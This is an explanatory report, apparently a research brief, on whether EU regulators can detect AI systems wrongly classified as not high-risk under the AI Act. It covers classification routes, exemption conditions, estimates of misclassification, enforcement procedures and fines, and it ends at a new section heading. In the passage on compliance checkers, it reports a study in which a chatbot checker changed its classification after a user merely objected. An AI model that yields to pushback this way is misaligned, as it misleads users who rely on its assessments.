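# Whether National Regulators Can Detect Misclassified High-Risk AI Systems

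## What is a misclassified high-risk AI system?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. A company's duties under the Act depend on how much harm its system could cause. The Act bans a short list of practices and sets few or no requirements for most software that uses AI. "High-risk" systems fall between these extremes. They include software that helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a residence permit, and AI that keeps medical devices and other regulated products safe.

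A misclassified system is one that the law counts as high-risk but that its provider, or sometimes its deployer, treats as not high-risk, by honest mistake or on purpose. Under the Act, the provider is the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The provider decides whether its system is high-risk, and no official has to approve that decision before the sale. Supervision comes afterwards, from market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on the market. An authority's chance of finding a misclassified system depends a good deal on how the misclassification came about.

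### Four tiers and two routes

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools and, since 2 December 2026, apps that generate nude images of people without their consent. The Act places almost no requirements on systems at the lowest level, minimal risk. The next level up carries transparency duties. For instance, a provider whose software generates images or text must mark the output as artificial. High-risk systems, the second-highest level, are legal, but their providers must first meet a long set of requirements.

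A system can become high-risk by two routes. One is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product's conformity. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the part of Annex I where the Act's duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

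The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves a specific use that Annex III names, such as evaluating job candidates or establishing a person's credit score. The list is fixed unless the Commission formally amends it.

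The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, is the main source on where the limits of these uses lie. It is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The privacy-software vendor Secure Privacy (2026) still expects market surveillance authorities to start from it, which seems right, because they have little else to use. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December, as far as public reporting shows, so the examples below could still change.

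Most of the difficulty in finding misclassified systems comes from the Annex III uses. A maker of a regulated product often already deals with an outside assessor, who may notice an AI component that the maker has played down, although some product laws let manufacturers rely on published technical standards and skip the assessor. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. For software that ranks CVs or scores borrowers, the provider's own judgement is the only check before the system reaches customers.

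### What a provider escapes

A provider that classifies a high-risk system as not high-risk avoids nearly all the requirements in Chapter III of the Act. If it classified the system correctly, it would have to run a risk-management process, meet quality criteria for its training and test data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also need a quality-management system and a conformity assessment before launch. After launch, it would have to monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

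Deployers of high-risk systems also have obligations, and some must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. If the provider wrongly classifies its system as low-risk, the employer or bank that buys it avoids these duties too. The buyer is well placed to notice the error but has little reason to complain about it.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if the system does only a minor or preparatory task. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The exemption is not available for systems classified as high-risk through Annex I.

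Condition (a) covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents or spotting duplicates. Software that files school applications by the grade applied for would qualify, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for the decision-maker would not, because the label is already a judgement.

Condition (b) covers systems that improve the result of a finished human activity, for example by polishing a text that somebody has drafted. A system that produces a substantially different solution has gone beyond improvement. Condition (c) covers systems that detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from those patterns. Such a system must not replace or influence a finished assessment without proper human review. The standard example is a check for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.

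Condition (d) covers tasks that prepare for an assessment, such as indexing, searching, linking files, or pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions. A system that recommends an outcome in an individual case does not meet this condition.

All four conditions depend on whether the system "materially influences" the outcome of a decision. The Commission's draft is a little awkward on how the conditions relate to this test. It provides for no separate risk assessment once a condition is met, yet the conditions must be interpreted in light of the test. A provider and an authority could agree on every technical fact about a system and still disagree about whether its output materially influences the decision.

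Two further rules limit the exemption. Providers cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one, because the Commission would assess the combined configuration as a single system. They also cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. The term "profiling" comes from EU data protection law and means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting who will do well in a job is. Many Annex III uses consist of evaluating individuals, so this rule keeps many systems from qualifying for the exemption.

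Two examples in the draft, both about software that writes job descriptions, show how similar exempt and high-risk systems can be. In the exempt version, a human recruiter first defines the tasks, qualifications and skills, and the software turns them into text. The Commission counts this as a narrow procedural task. In the high-risk version, the software works out the necessary qualifications itself from a rough description of the post, or compares candidates' CVs with the description and recommends who is suitable. A customer might see the same product name and nearly the same screen in both versions.

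A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market. The document should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, state which exemption condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must give this document to a market surveillance authority on request and register the system in an EU database.

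### Intended purpose, and why a disclaimer is not enough

An AI system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, reproduces the definition. A use outside that purpose that people could still be expected to attempt counts as "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

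A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it, and adding a human reviewer does not help the provider avoid that classification. The European Commission considers that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. It can matter only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider generally cannot avoid high-risk classification by selling software for every office task and writing "not for use in recruitment" in the terms of service. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include them, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, product positioning or general presentation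 promote the excluded use. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and the same across all materials.

Read literally, this rule would make a general assistant high-risk if it is advertised for any task with no consistent exclusions, and many products are advertised in roughly that way. It is uncertain whether authorities will enforce the rule this strictly, and the final guidelines may soften it. The rule does help with detection, because much of the evidence about intended purpose is public advertising, and an official can read a product page without asking the provider for anything.

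A disclaimer still has some value under the amended Article 25. If a provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, the provider does not have to give documentation to someone who changes it anyway.

### One recruitment tool, three ways to go wrong

Misclassified systems fall into three groups, and the same software can belong to any of them. Suppose a small company sells a tool that reads incoming CVs.

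**Declared exemption.** In its original form the tool picks out names, degrees and previous employers, and files them in a database that recruiters can search. Its provider accepts that the tool falls under Annex III, claims the Article 6(3) exemption, writes the assessment and registers the system. On the Commission's reading the provider is right, since the draft contains almost exactly this example among the exempt systems. (The draft calls the task "narrow procedural" but cites the letter for preparatory tasks. Classification is evidently fiddly for its drafters too.)

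A year later the company adds a score for how well each applicant fits the vacancy. Suitability scores fall within the recruitment use in Annex III, and scoring people from their personal data is profiling, so the exemption no longer applies. If the company leaves its old registration in place, the system is misclassified. An authority can see from the registration that the system exists, who makes it and on what ground the provider claimed the exemption. It still has to examine the product, because the registration describes last year's version.

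**Undeclared system.** Suppose the company sells the scoring version from the start and never accepts that Annex III applies. It calls the product workflow software and argues that recruiters, not the tool, make the decisions. That argument fails under the draft guidelines, but no one tells the company so. The company doesn't register the system or write an assessment, because the duty to write one falls on providers that accept the Annex III label and then claim the exemption. It therefore leaves fewer records than a provider that claims the exemption, even though its legal position is weaker.

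A company can also misclassify a system by honest mistake. In the Commission's draft, software that sends applicants a personalised acknowledgement email falls within Annex III and needs the exemption, with the documentation and registration that come with it. Software that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements falls outside Annex III and needs none of these. I doubt many providers would classify both correctly.

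**Repurposed system.** In the last version, the company sells the same text-sorting engine as a general office product for invoices, letters and customer emails, and all its materials rule out recruitment. An employer loads 400 job applications into it and asks for the best twenty. Under Article 25(1), whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original company stops being the provider of that particular system. The employer may therefore have become the provider of an unregistered high-risk system without realising it. The Act does not fully settle when use alone, without any technical change, modifies the intended purpose, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The software company may not know what the employer has done, and the employer holds the evidence.

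The difference between a repurposed system and an undeclared one is often the marketing. If the company's website had shown a recruiter using the system to sort applicants, and only the terms of service had excluded that use, the system would have been high-risk from the day it went on sale, and the company would be responsible.

### When the rules start, and which systems they miss

The rules for high-risk systems are not enforceable yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. EU legislators said they delayed the rules because both the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for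 high-risk systems had come out by then, on quality management. The classification rules in Article 6 apply from the same postponed dates, so before 2 December 2027 there is, strictly speaking, no misclassified Annex III system for an authority to find.

Even after that, many systems will stay outside the rules. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems that were already on the market before the relevant date only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". People often paraphrase this as "substantial modification", a separately defined term, and the preamble of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. The grace period applies to the type and model, not to each individual copy. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, the provider can keep selling units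 of the same model as long as the design stays the same.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

This means an authority has to establish when the first unit of a system went on sale and what the provider has changed since, as well as what the system does. A CV-ranking tool launched in October 2027 and left unchanged is outside the Act's high-risk duties, while an identical tool launched in late December is inside them. Software companies update their products constantly, so many older systems will probably lose their exemption within a few years, but the provider holds the version history and will argue that a given update was minor.

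### What counts as detection

In this report, an authority detects a misclassified system when it identifies a particular system and concludes that its classification is wrong. A survey suggesting that some share of recruitment tools are misclassified does not count as detection, because it does not identify a particular system. A complaint or newspaper story does not count either, until the authority has investigated it and concluded that the system is misclassified. The authority does not need to prove that the provider misclassified the system deliberately. It can also detect a misclassified system and then fail to make the provider correct the classification or to impose a fine.

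## How many high-risk systems are there, and how often are they misclassified?

Nobody knows how many high-risk AI systems are on the EU market. Providers don't have to register them until the high-risk rules apply, and the published figures are either shares of a small sample or assumptions made for cost calculations. Authorities need an estimate to plan their searches, but the evidence supports only a very rough one.

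### Estimates of the high-risk share

In its 2021 impact assessment for the first draft of the Act, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. This is the most cited figure, but it was used to estimate the law's cost to businesses and seems to have been closer to an assumption than a finding. In the supporting study, consultants used 10% of AI investment and admitted that "the actual proportion is unknown". Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quoted that admission when he criticised the cost estimates.

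For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in companies, applied the draft rules to 106 AI systems that companies use in their business functions. Its staff judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere between 18% and 58%.

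That analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which removes some systems from the high-risk group. The list later grew to 641 systems in appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), but most of them are industrial, and the institute acknowledges a bias toward Germany and the EU.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026) is the largest attempt to count high-risk systems under the final Act. The institute collected descriptions of 2,451 uses from the websites and product materials of 628 German AI startups, sorted them with a language model and had legal reviewers check the results. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. The institute concluded that the Commission's range does not hold for German startups and that authorities will face more high-risk systems than they planned for.

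The data don't fully support that conclusion. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute reported a share of companies and classified each by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each. High-risk uses would make up about 6% of the total if each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one, and about a quarter if all their uses were high-risk, so the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% could still be right. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which raises its figure, and German startups don't represent the European market well.

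### Why there is no count

Converting a share into a number of systems requires knowing the total, and nobody knows that either. The EU database will not provide it, because undeclared systems will never appear there. A 2020 European Commission survey of 9,640 firms in 30 European countries found that companies buy AI from outside suppliers more often than they build it. Many of those suppliers are outside the EU. Other systems are built for a single customer and appear in no catalogue. It is also unclear what counts as one system, since a product with five modules and monthly updates could be one or several.

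Public bodies are only starting to keep records. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, is also their market surveillance authority under the AI Act. It published an inventory of their AI systems in December 2025. Participation was voluntary, and the exercise was among the first by any market surveillance authority, according to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*. The EDPS (2025) found that, for potential Annex III systems, the institutions were more often users than developers and reported little profiling. There may be little profiling, or staff may not have recognised it.

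The Commission's cost figures give a rough total. Its impact assessment assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 and that EU investment in AI would reach at most €65 billion in 2025. Dividing the investment by the cost per system gives about 380,000 systems, of which 5% to 15% is 19,000 to 57,000.

This estimate is unreliable. The €65 billion matches the higher of two market forecasts that the Commission reproduced, and the lower one, about €32 billion, would give only 190,000 systems. Both forecasts cover one year of spending, so they miss older systems, and they include spending on things other than new systems. The €170,000 cost per system is also out of date. A company can now build a CV-ranking tool on a rented language model for a small fraction of that, and at €50,000 per system the same €65 billion would pay for 1.3 million systems.

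### Honest mistakes

Some providers will misclassify their systems despite trying to classify them correctly. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff as they classified AI systems with an online questionnaire. In the first round, 11 people each classified a system from their own work while the researchers watched. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own.

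Another 67 people then used a revised version on their own. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine had trouble working out whether another EU product law applied and required an outside assessment. Wording also caused problems in the first round, when several people answered the questions about banned practices based on how the system might be misused, although the questions were about its intended use. They often ended up in the wrong category.

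Schnitzer and colleagues were looking for where people struggle, so their results give no error rate. Their participants also had help that many providers lack, including a tutorial, worked examples and questions that two legal experts had checked. A ten-person software company reading the Act on its own would probably do worse.

A company may well use a free online checker to assess its obligations under the EU AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 checkers, including the European Commission's own. They invented six cases, among them a CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and ran each through the eight checkers that use questionnaires. In the resulting 48 reports, an average of 65% of sentences contained hedging language, compared with 83% for the Commission's checker. None of the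 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

Chatbot-style checkers gave inconsistent answers. One checker classified a system as prohibited when the checker ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. Both wrong answers were too strict, which is harmless from an authority's point of view, but it is worrying that an objection was enough to change the result. Tao and colleagues warn that users can leave out facts, describe the system vaguely or keep asking until they get an answer they prefer, and then end up with a professional-looking report that supports the wrong classification. They did not determine the legally correct answer for every case, so they could not calculate how often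 the checkers were wrong.

A test of AI assistants comes closer to giving an error rate. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 questions about the Act, each with criteria for a correct answer. They tested eight assistants based on large language models, five purpose-built for this kind of work and three assembled from off-the-shelf parts. The assistants answered once in a plain version and once after a simulated user challenged their first answer. Another language model graded everything three times, and a human reviewer agreed with it in all 50 gradings sampled. The best assistants met every criterion on about 90% of the questions and the worst on about 62%.

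The two questions with the most failures both concern tasks that the Article 6(3) exemption covers. One was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The assistants failed 45 of 48 gradings, typically because they answered "not necessarily" when the benchmark required a clear "no". They failed 43 of 48 on a similar question about systems that detect patterns in past decisions. Virgolin and colleagues concede that these results may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a flat answer.

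The assistants were arguably right. A deduplication tool that also profiles applicants is high-risk whatever its main task, so "not necessarily" is a fair statement of the law. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often the assistants would misclassify a system, but it is fairly good evidence that careful readers disagree about the exemption, even on textbook examples.

Providers also make honest errors in both directions. A provider that treats harmless software as high-risk wastes money but breaks no rule, so the share of participants who had difficulty in the Schnitzer study (31%) can't simply be used as a misclassification rate.

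### The incentive to avoid the rules

Deliberate misclassification only understates risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a provider's duties grow with the risk level, so it has a reason to aim for a lower one. They expect "risk hacking" if the law lets providers decide how to measure risk, because providers could choose or manipulate the measurements until the system falls below the threshold.

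The temptation to misclassify a system depends on the cost of complying, and published estimates of that cost are far apart. The European Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body has to check it. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems and would not pay the second amount. If these figures are right, few companies would risk an investigation to save the money.

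The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes a much higher estimate from the consultants' supporting study. For a company with 50 employees, setting up and maintaining compliance for one product would cost €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, more than 30 times the Commission's figure. The most likely explanation is the quality-management system, which a medical-device maker already has but a startup selling recruitment software would have to build from nothing. Axel Voss raised this problem in 2022 and compared the Commission's work with its impact assessment for the General Data Protection Regulation, which calculated the savings for businesses but left out the compliance costs.

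Both estimates predate the final text, and neither has been tested in practice. The higher one is probably more accurate for small companies that have never sold a regulated product. Small companies are also the least likely to have a lawyer who would challenge a convenient interpretation of the rules.

Some providers will avoid the duties lawfully, without misclassifying anything, by dropping the feature that makes a system high-risk or by staying out of recruitment. The European Commission expected in 2021 that some investment might move to uses outside the rules.

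Claiming the Article 6(3) exemption takes much less work than complying. A provider needs a written assessment and an entry in the EU database, which probably take a few days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the registration burden for exempted systems, and the German AI industry association KIBV (2026) welcomed the change. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, opposed it in a joint opinion, warning of "an undesirable incentive for providers to unduly invoke this exemption". Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that requires providers to register exempted systems, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation.

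Registration discourages weak claims, but a provider that knows its claim is weak can instead deny that Annex III applies and register nothing. It faces no consequences until somebody notices. Nobody knows how many providers will do this, because the rules do not apply yet.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below are for the end of 2028, about a year after the Annex III rules start. Each is the product of four factors: the number of AI systems on the EU market, the share of those that are high-risk, the share of high-risk systems that the rules already cover because they are new or have changed significantly, and the share of covered systems that providers wrongly treat as not high-risk.

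The totals come from the two market forecasts, with a rough midpoint for the middle case. The high-risk shares come from the Commission's range. The share that the rules already cover is a guess.

The estimate of the share of high-risk systems that are misclassified starts from appliedAI's 2023 sample, in which 18 of every 100 systems were clearly high-risk and 40 were unclear. It assumes that half of the unclear systems were really high-risk, which makes 38 in all, and that providers classify the clear cases correctly. If every provider of an unclear high-risk system classifies it as not high-risk, 20 of the 38 are misclassified, or about half. The share is about a quarter if half of these providers do so, and about 10% if one in five does.

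| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems on the EU market | 190,000 | 280,000 | 380,000 |
| Share that is high-risk | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Share of those already under the rules | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of those misclassified | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Misclassified systems** | **about 240** | **about 3,500** | **about 21,000** |

Spread evenly over the 27 member states, these totals come to about 9 systems per country in the low case, 130 in the middle case and 780 in the high case. The high figure is roughly 90 times the low one. The misclassified share accounts for more of that gap than any other input and has the weakest evidence behind it. Clear final guidelines from the Commission would lower the share, while providers that ignore the rules even in obvious cases would raise it.

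The true number could exceed the high estimate if lower development costs have multiplied the number of systems. The table also omits repurposed systems. Every employer that ranks job applicants with a general-purpose assistant might create one, and there is no sound basis for estimating how many employers do this.

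## What can an authority do once it suspects a wrong classification?

The AI Act has a special procedure for wrongly claimed Article 6(3) exemptions (Article 80), but none for undeclared or repurposed systems. An authority has to pursue those through Articles 79 and 83, which deal with dangerous and improperly documented systems, and through general EU product law.

These procedures have applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before any Annex III system can be misclassified. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Articles 74, 79, 80 and 83 unchanged, but it changed the fines and gave more cases to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems.

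### Article 80 step by step

The provider of the CV tool registered it as exempt and later added a suitability score. Under Article 80, an authority must evaluate the tool once it has "sufficient reason" to consider the tool high-risk, a phrase the Act does not define. A hunch is presumably too little, but a product page that advertises candidate scores should be enough, because promotional material helps determine a system's intended purpose.

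An authority can look for a sufficient reason by running its own checks, which Article 80(8) allows, especially using the EU database. It can also ask any provider that claims the exemption for the written assessment. It will need to ask often, because the Omnibus removed the provider's summary of why the exemption applies from the database entry.

The authority must then test the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. The Act sets no deadline for this evaluation. The guidelines are not binding, so a court can disregard them, and a provider with a borderline system may think a lawsuit worthwhile.

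If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply and can set a time limit. General product law normally gives the provider at least ten working days to respond before the order takes effect. The provider must correct the system everywhere in the EU. If people use the system in other member states, the authority must also report its findings and order to the Commission and the other governments.

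A provider that misses the time limit faces a fine, and the authority must restrict the system, ban it or take it off the national market. The authority notifies the other countries, which must take matching measures if nobody objects within three months. The Commission settles any objections. The notification must give the cause of the problem, and the Act lists four: a banned practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, faulty standards, or a breach of the transparency rules. Misclassification is not one of them, so these notifications may never show how many misclassified systems the authorities found.

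### Undeclared systems

Article 80 covers systems that a provider has classified as not high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)". A provider that denies that Annex III applies has made no such classification. The article's heading is broader and refers only to "application of Annex III", so an authority might argue that the article covers these systems too. The argument is weak, because the evaluation under Article 80 tests whether a system meets the exemption conditions, which this provider never invoked.

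Article 79, the main alternative, requires the authority to evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition of risk comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the European Union's general law on checking products after they reach the market. It means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. Evidence that a CV-ranking tool marks down women would meet this definition, but evidence that the tool ranks CVs without the required paperwork might not, even though the tool is then plainly misclassified.

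Once the authority has reason to see a risk, Article 79 is stricter than Article 80. The authority checks the system against every requirement in the Act, and an undeclared system will fail most of them. The provider then has at most 15 working days to fix the failures, whereas Article 80 sets no maximum. That is too little time to build a quality-management system, so in practice the provider would have to withdraw the product.

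Article 83 applies when a system lacks the CE marking (the label showing that a product meets EU requirements), the declaration of conformity, the database registration or the technical documentation, even if the system poses no risk. An undeclared system usually lacks all four. But only high-risk systems need the CE marking and the declaration, so the authority first has to establish that the system is high-risk, and Article 83 contains no procedure for doing so.

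An authority can fall back on Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020, which requires it to order corrective action when a product does not conform to EU law, whether or not the product is dangerous. Article 74 of the AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems, so an authority can stop an undeclared system. But it has no clear duty to investigate a system that shows no sign of causing harm, and an overworked authority will be tempted to leave such cases alone.

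An authority's best route seems to be Article 83 combined with Article 16 when the product's marketing makes the Annex III use obvious, and Article 79 when there is evidence of harm. Neither route applies to many regulated products under Annex I, because the product laws have their own equivalent procedures, which take precedence.

### Repurposed systems

When a system has been repurposed, the authority first has to work out who is responsible. DLA Piper (2026) points to the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT, while Freshfields notes that the provider may remain responsible if it marketed the tool broadly. If an employer sorts job applications with a general assistant, either the employer or the assistant's provider could therefore be the offender.

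Article 79 suits these cases best because the authority can address its order to any "relevant operator", which includes deployers. Articles 80 and 83 are aimed at providers. The remedy is also simple, since an employer can stop using the assistant for recruitment the same day.

The case may also fall to the AI Office instead of the national authority. The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The main exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts. Employers that only use such a system stay under national supervision. If a recruiter ranks applicants with ChatGPT, the national authority can pursue the recruiter, but the AI Office decides whether OpenAI's marketing made the product high-risk.

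A national authority can ask the AI Office to act. Its request must name the company, describe the facts and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will take the case.

### Which powers need a suspicion first?

Most of the investigative powers don't require suspicion, as the table shows. But Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to act proportionately, and each member state decides whether its authority can use these powers directly or must go through a court or another public body.

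| Power | Legal basis | Suspicion needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Request the provider's exemption assessment | AI Act, Article 6(4) | No |
| Demand documents, data and technical information | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(a) | No |
| Inspect premises without notice | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | No, but national law may require a court's approval |
| Buy the product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(j) | No |
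| Access training, validation and testing data | AI Act, Article 74(12) | No, but only for high-risk systems and only where necessary |
| Access source code | AI Act, Article 74(13) | No, but only for high-risk systems, with a reasoned request and after other methods fall short |
| Open a formal evaluation | AI Act, Articles 79 and 80 | Yes |

The two powers over training data and source code apply to high-risk systems, but a provider in a classification dispute denies that its system is high-risk. According to the wording on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and only if tests and documents have proved insufficient. Determining whether the system is high-risk is not a permitted reason.

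Classification depends mainly on what a system is for, whether it profiles people and how its output affects decisions. An authority can usually establish these points from sales material, user manuals and an ordinary customer account, all of which it can get under Regulation 2019/1020.

Buying software undercover could be an authority's most useful power. An official could open an account as a fictitious employer, upload thirty invented CVs and see whether the software ranks them. That would take an afternoon and wouldn't alert the provider. It won't work for software built for a single customer, and it is hard to do with products sold only after weeks of meetings.

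Under Article 74(5), authorities can inspect and acquire samples "remotely, as appropriate". Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, take this to suggest that an authority need not be in the same country as the company, but note that the Act does not explain the term. They also criticise the vague conditions on access to data and code, which leave companies much to dispute. For tools that police or migration authorities develop themselves, the technical documentation stays on those authorities' premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may read it.

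Authorities have less power in practice over companies outside the EU. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU, but a provider that treats its system as low-risk will not have done so. The authority can write to the provider, test the product online and question its European customers. If the provider ignores the letters, the authority's only remaining threat is to remove the product from the market.

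### Do the fines deter?

Article 80 provides for a fine if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements, or if it failed to correct the system in time. To fine a provider for misclassification, the authority has to prove that purpose, probably with internal emails or sales presentations that contradict the written assessment. A failure to correct the system in time is much easier to prove.

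It is less clear whether an authority can fine a provider that made an honest mistake and corrected it promptly. Article 80 does not provide for such a fine, but Article 99 allows fines for breaches of a provider's duties under Article 16 of the AI Act. A company that sold a high-risk system without a conformity assessment breached those duties. On that reading, an authority could still fine it for the period before the correction.

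The wording favours the view that Article 99 covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion. Article 99 does not mention Article 80, so even a fine for deliberate evasion seems to depend on the same breach of Article 16 as a fine for an honest mistake. The objection to this view is that there would be little reason for Article 80 to single out deliberate evasion if every misclassification already led to a fine.

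A fine would still be unlikely. An authority deciding whether to impose one must consider whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently, how well it cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a very similar list of factors in data protection law and ruled that authorities can fine companies only for intentional or negligent breaches. If courts apply the same rule here, a provider should avoid a fine if it took reasonable care with an ambiguous case, but not if it never read Annex III.

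In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the maximum fine for these breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 staff. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €4.5 million. Giving an authority misleading information carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and the lower amount again applies to smaller companies.

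For a small company, the maximum fine can be lower than the cost of complying with the law. A recruitment-software company with 50 employees and a turnover of €5 million, for example, faces a maximum fine of €150,000, while the higher of the two published estimates puts its first-year compliance cost at €216,000 to €319,000. On that estimate, the maximum fine is below the compliance cost for any small company with a turnover under about €7 million.

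The Commission estimates that compliance costs €6,000 to €7,000, so the maximum fine is more than 20 times the cost. But if a small provider has a one in twenty chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most €7,500, roughly what compliance would have cost. The size of the fine therefore matters little to a small provider unless detection is fairly likely.

There are deterrents besides fines. A provider that an authority catches still has to pay for compliance, and may lose its product and customers in the meantime. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* lists lost market access and damage to reputation alongside the fines. For a company with one product, a three-week withdrawal deadline could be worse than any of these. However, a provider that claims a doubtful exemption can wait until somebody objects, correct the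 system within the time limit and quite possibly avoid a fine.

Public bodies and some providers may face no fine under the Act's standard scale. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, which use many of the systems in Annex III, including those for policing and migration. The standard scale does not cover providers that qualify for the exemption but fail to document or register it, so any penalty for them depends on national law. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision of the Act.

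### No precedents

No authority can have found an Annex III system misclassified yet, and no court is known to have ruled on the classification of an AI system under the Act. Older product law offers little help. Regulation 2019/1020 has applied since July 2021, but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no national court had referred a question about it to the Court of Justice. The first authority to reclassify a system will have to defend its reading of "sufficient reason" and "materially influences" without a judgment to cite.

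## Where do clues come from, and how much can complaints reveal?

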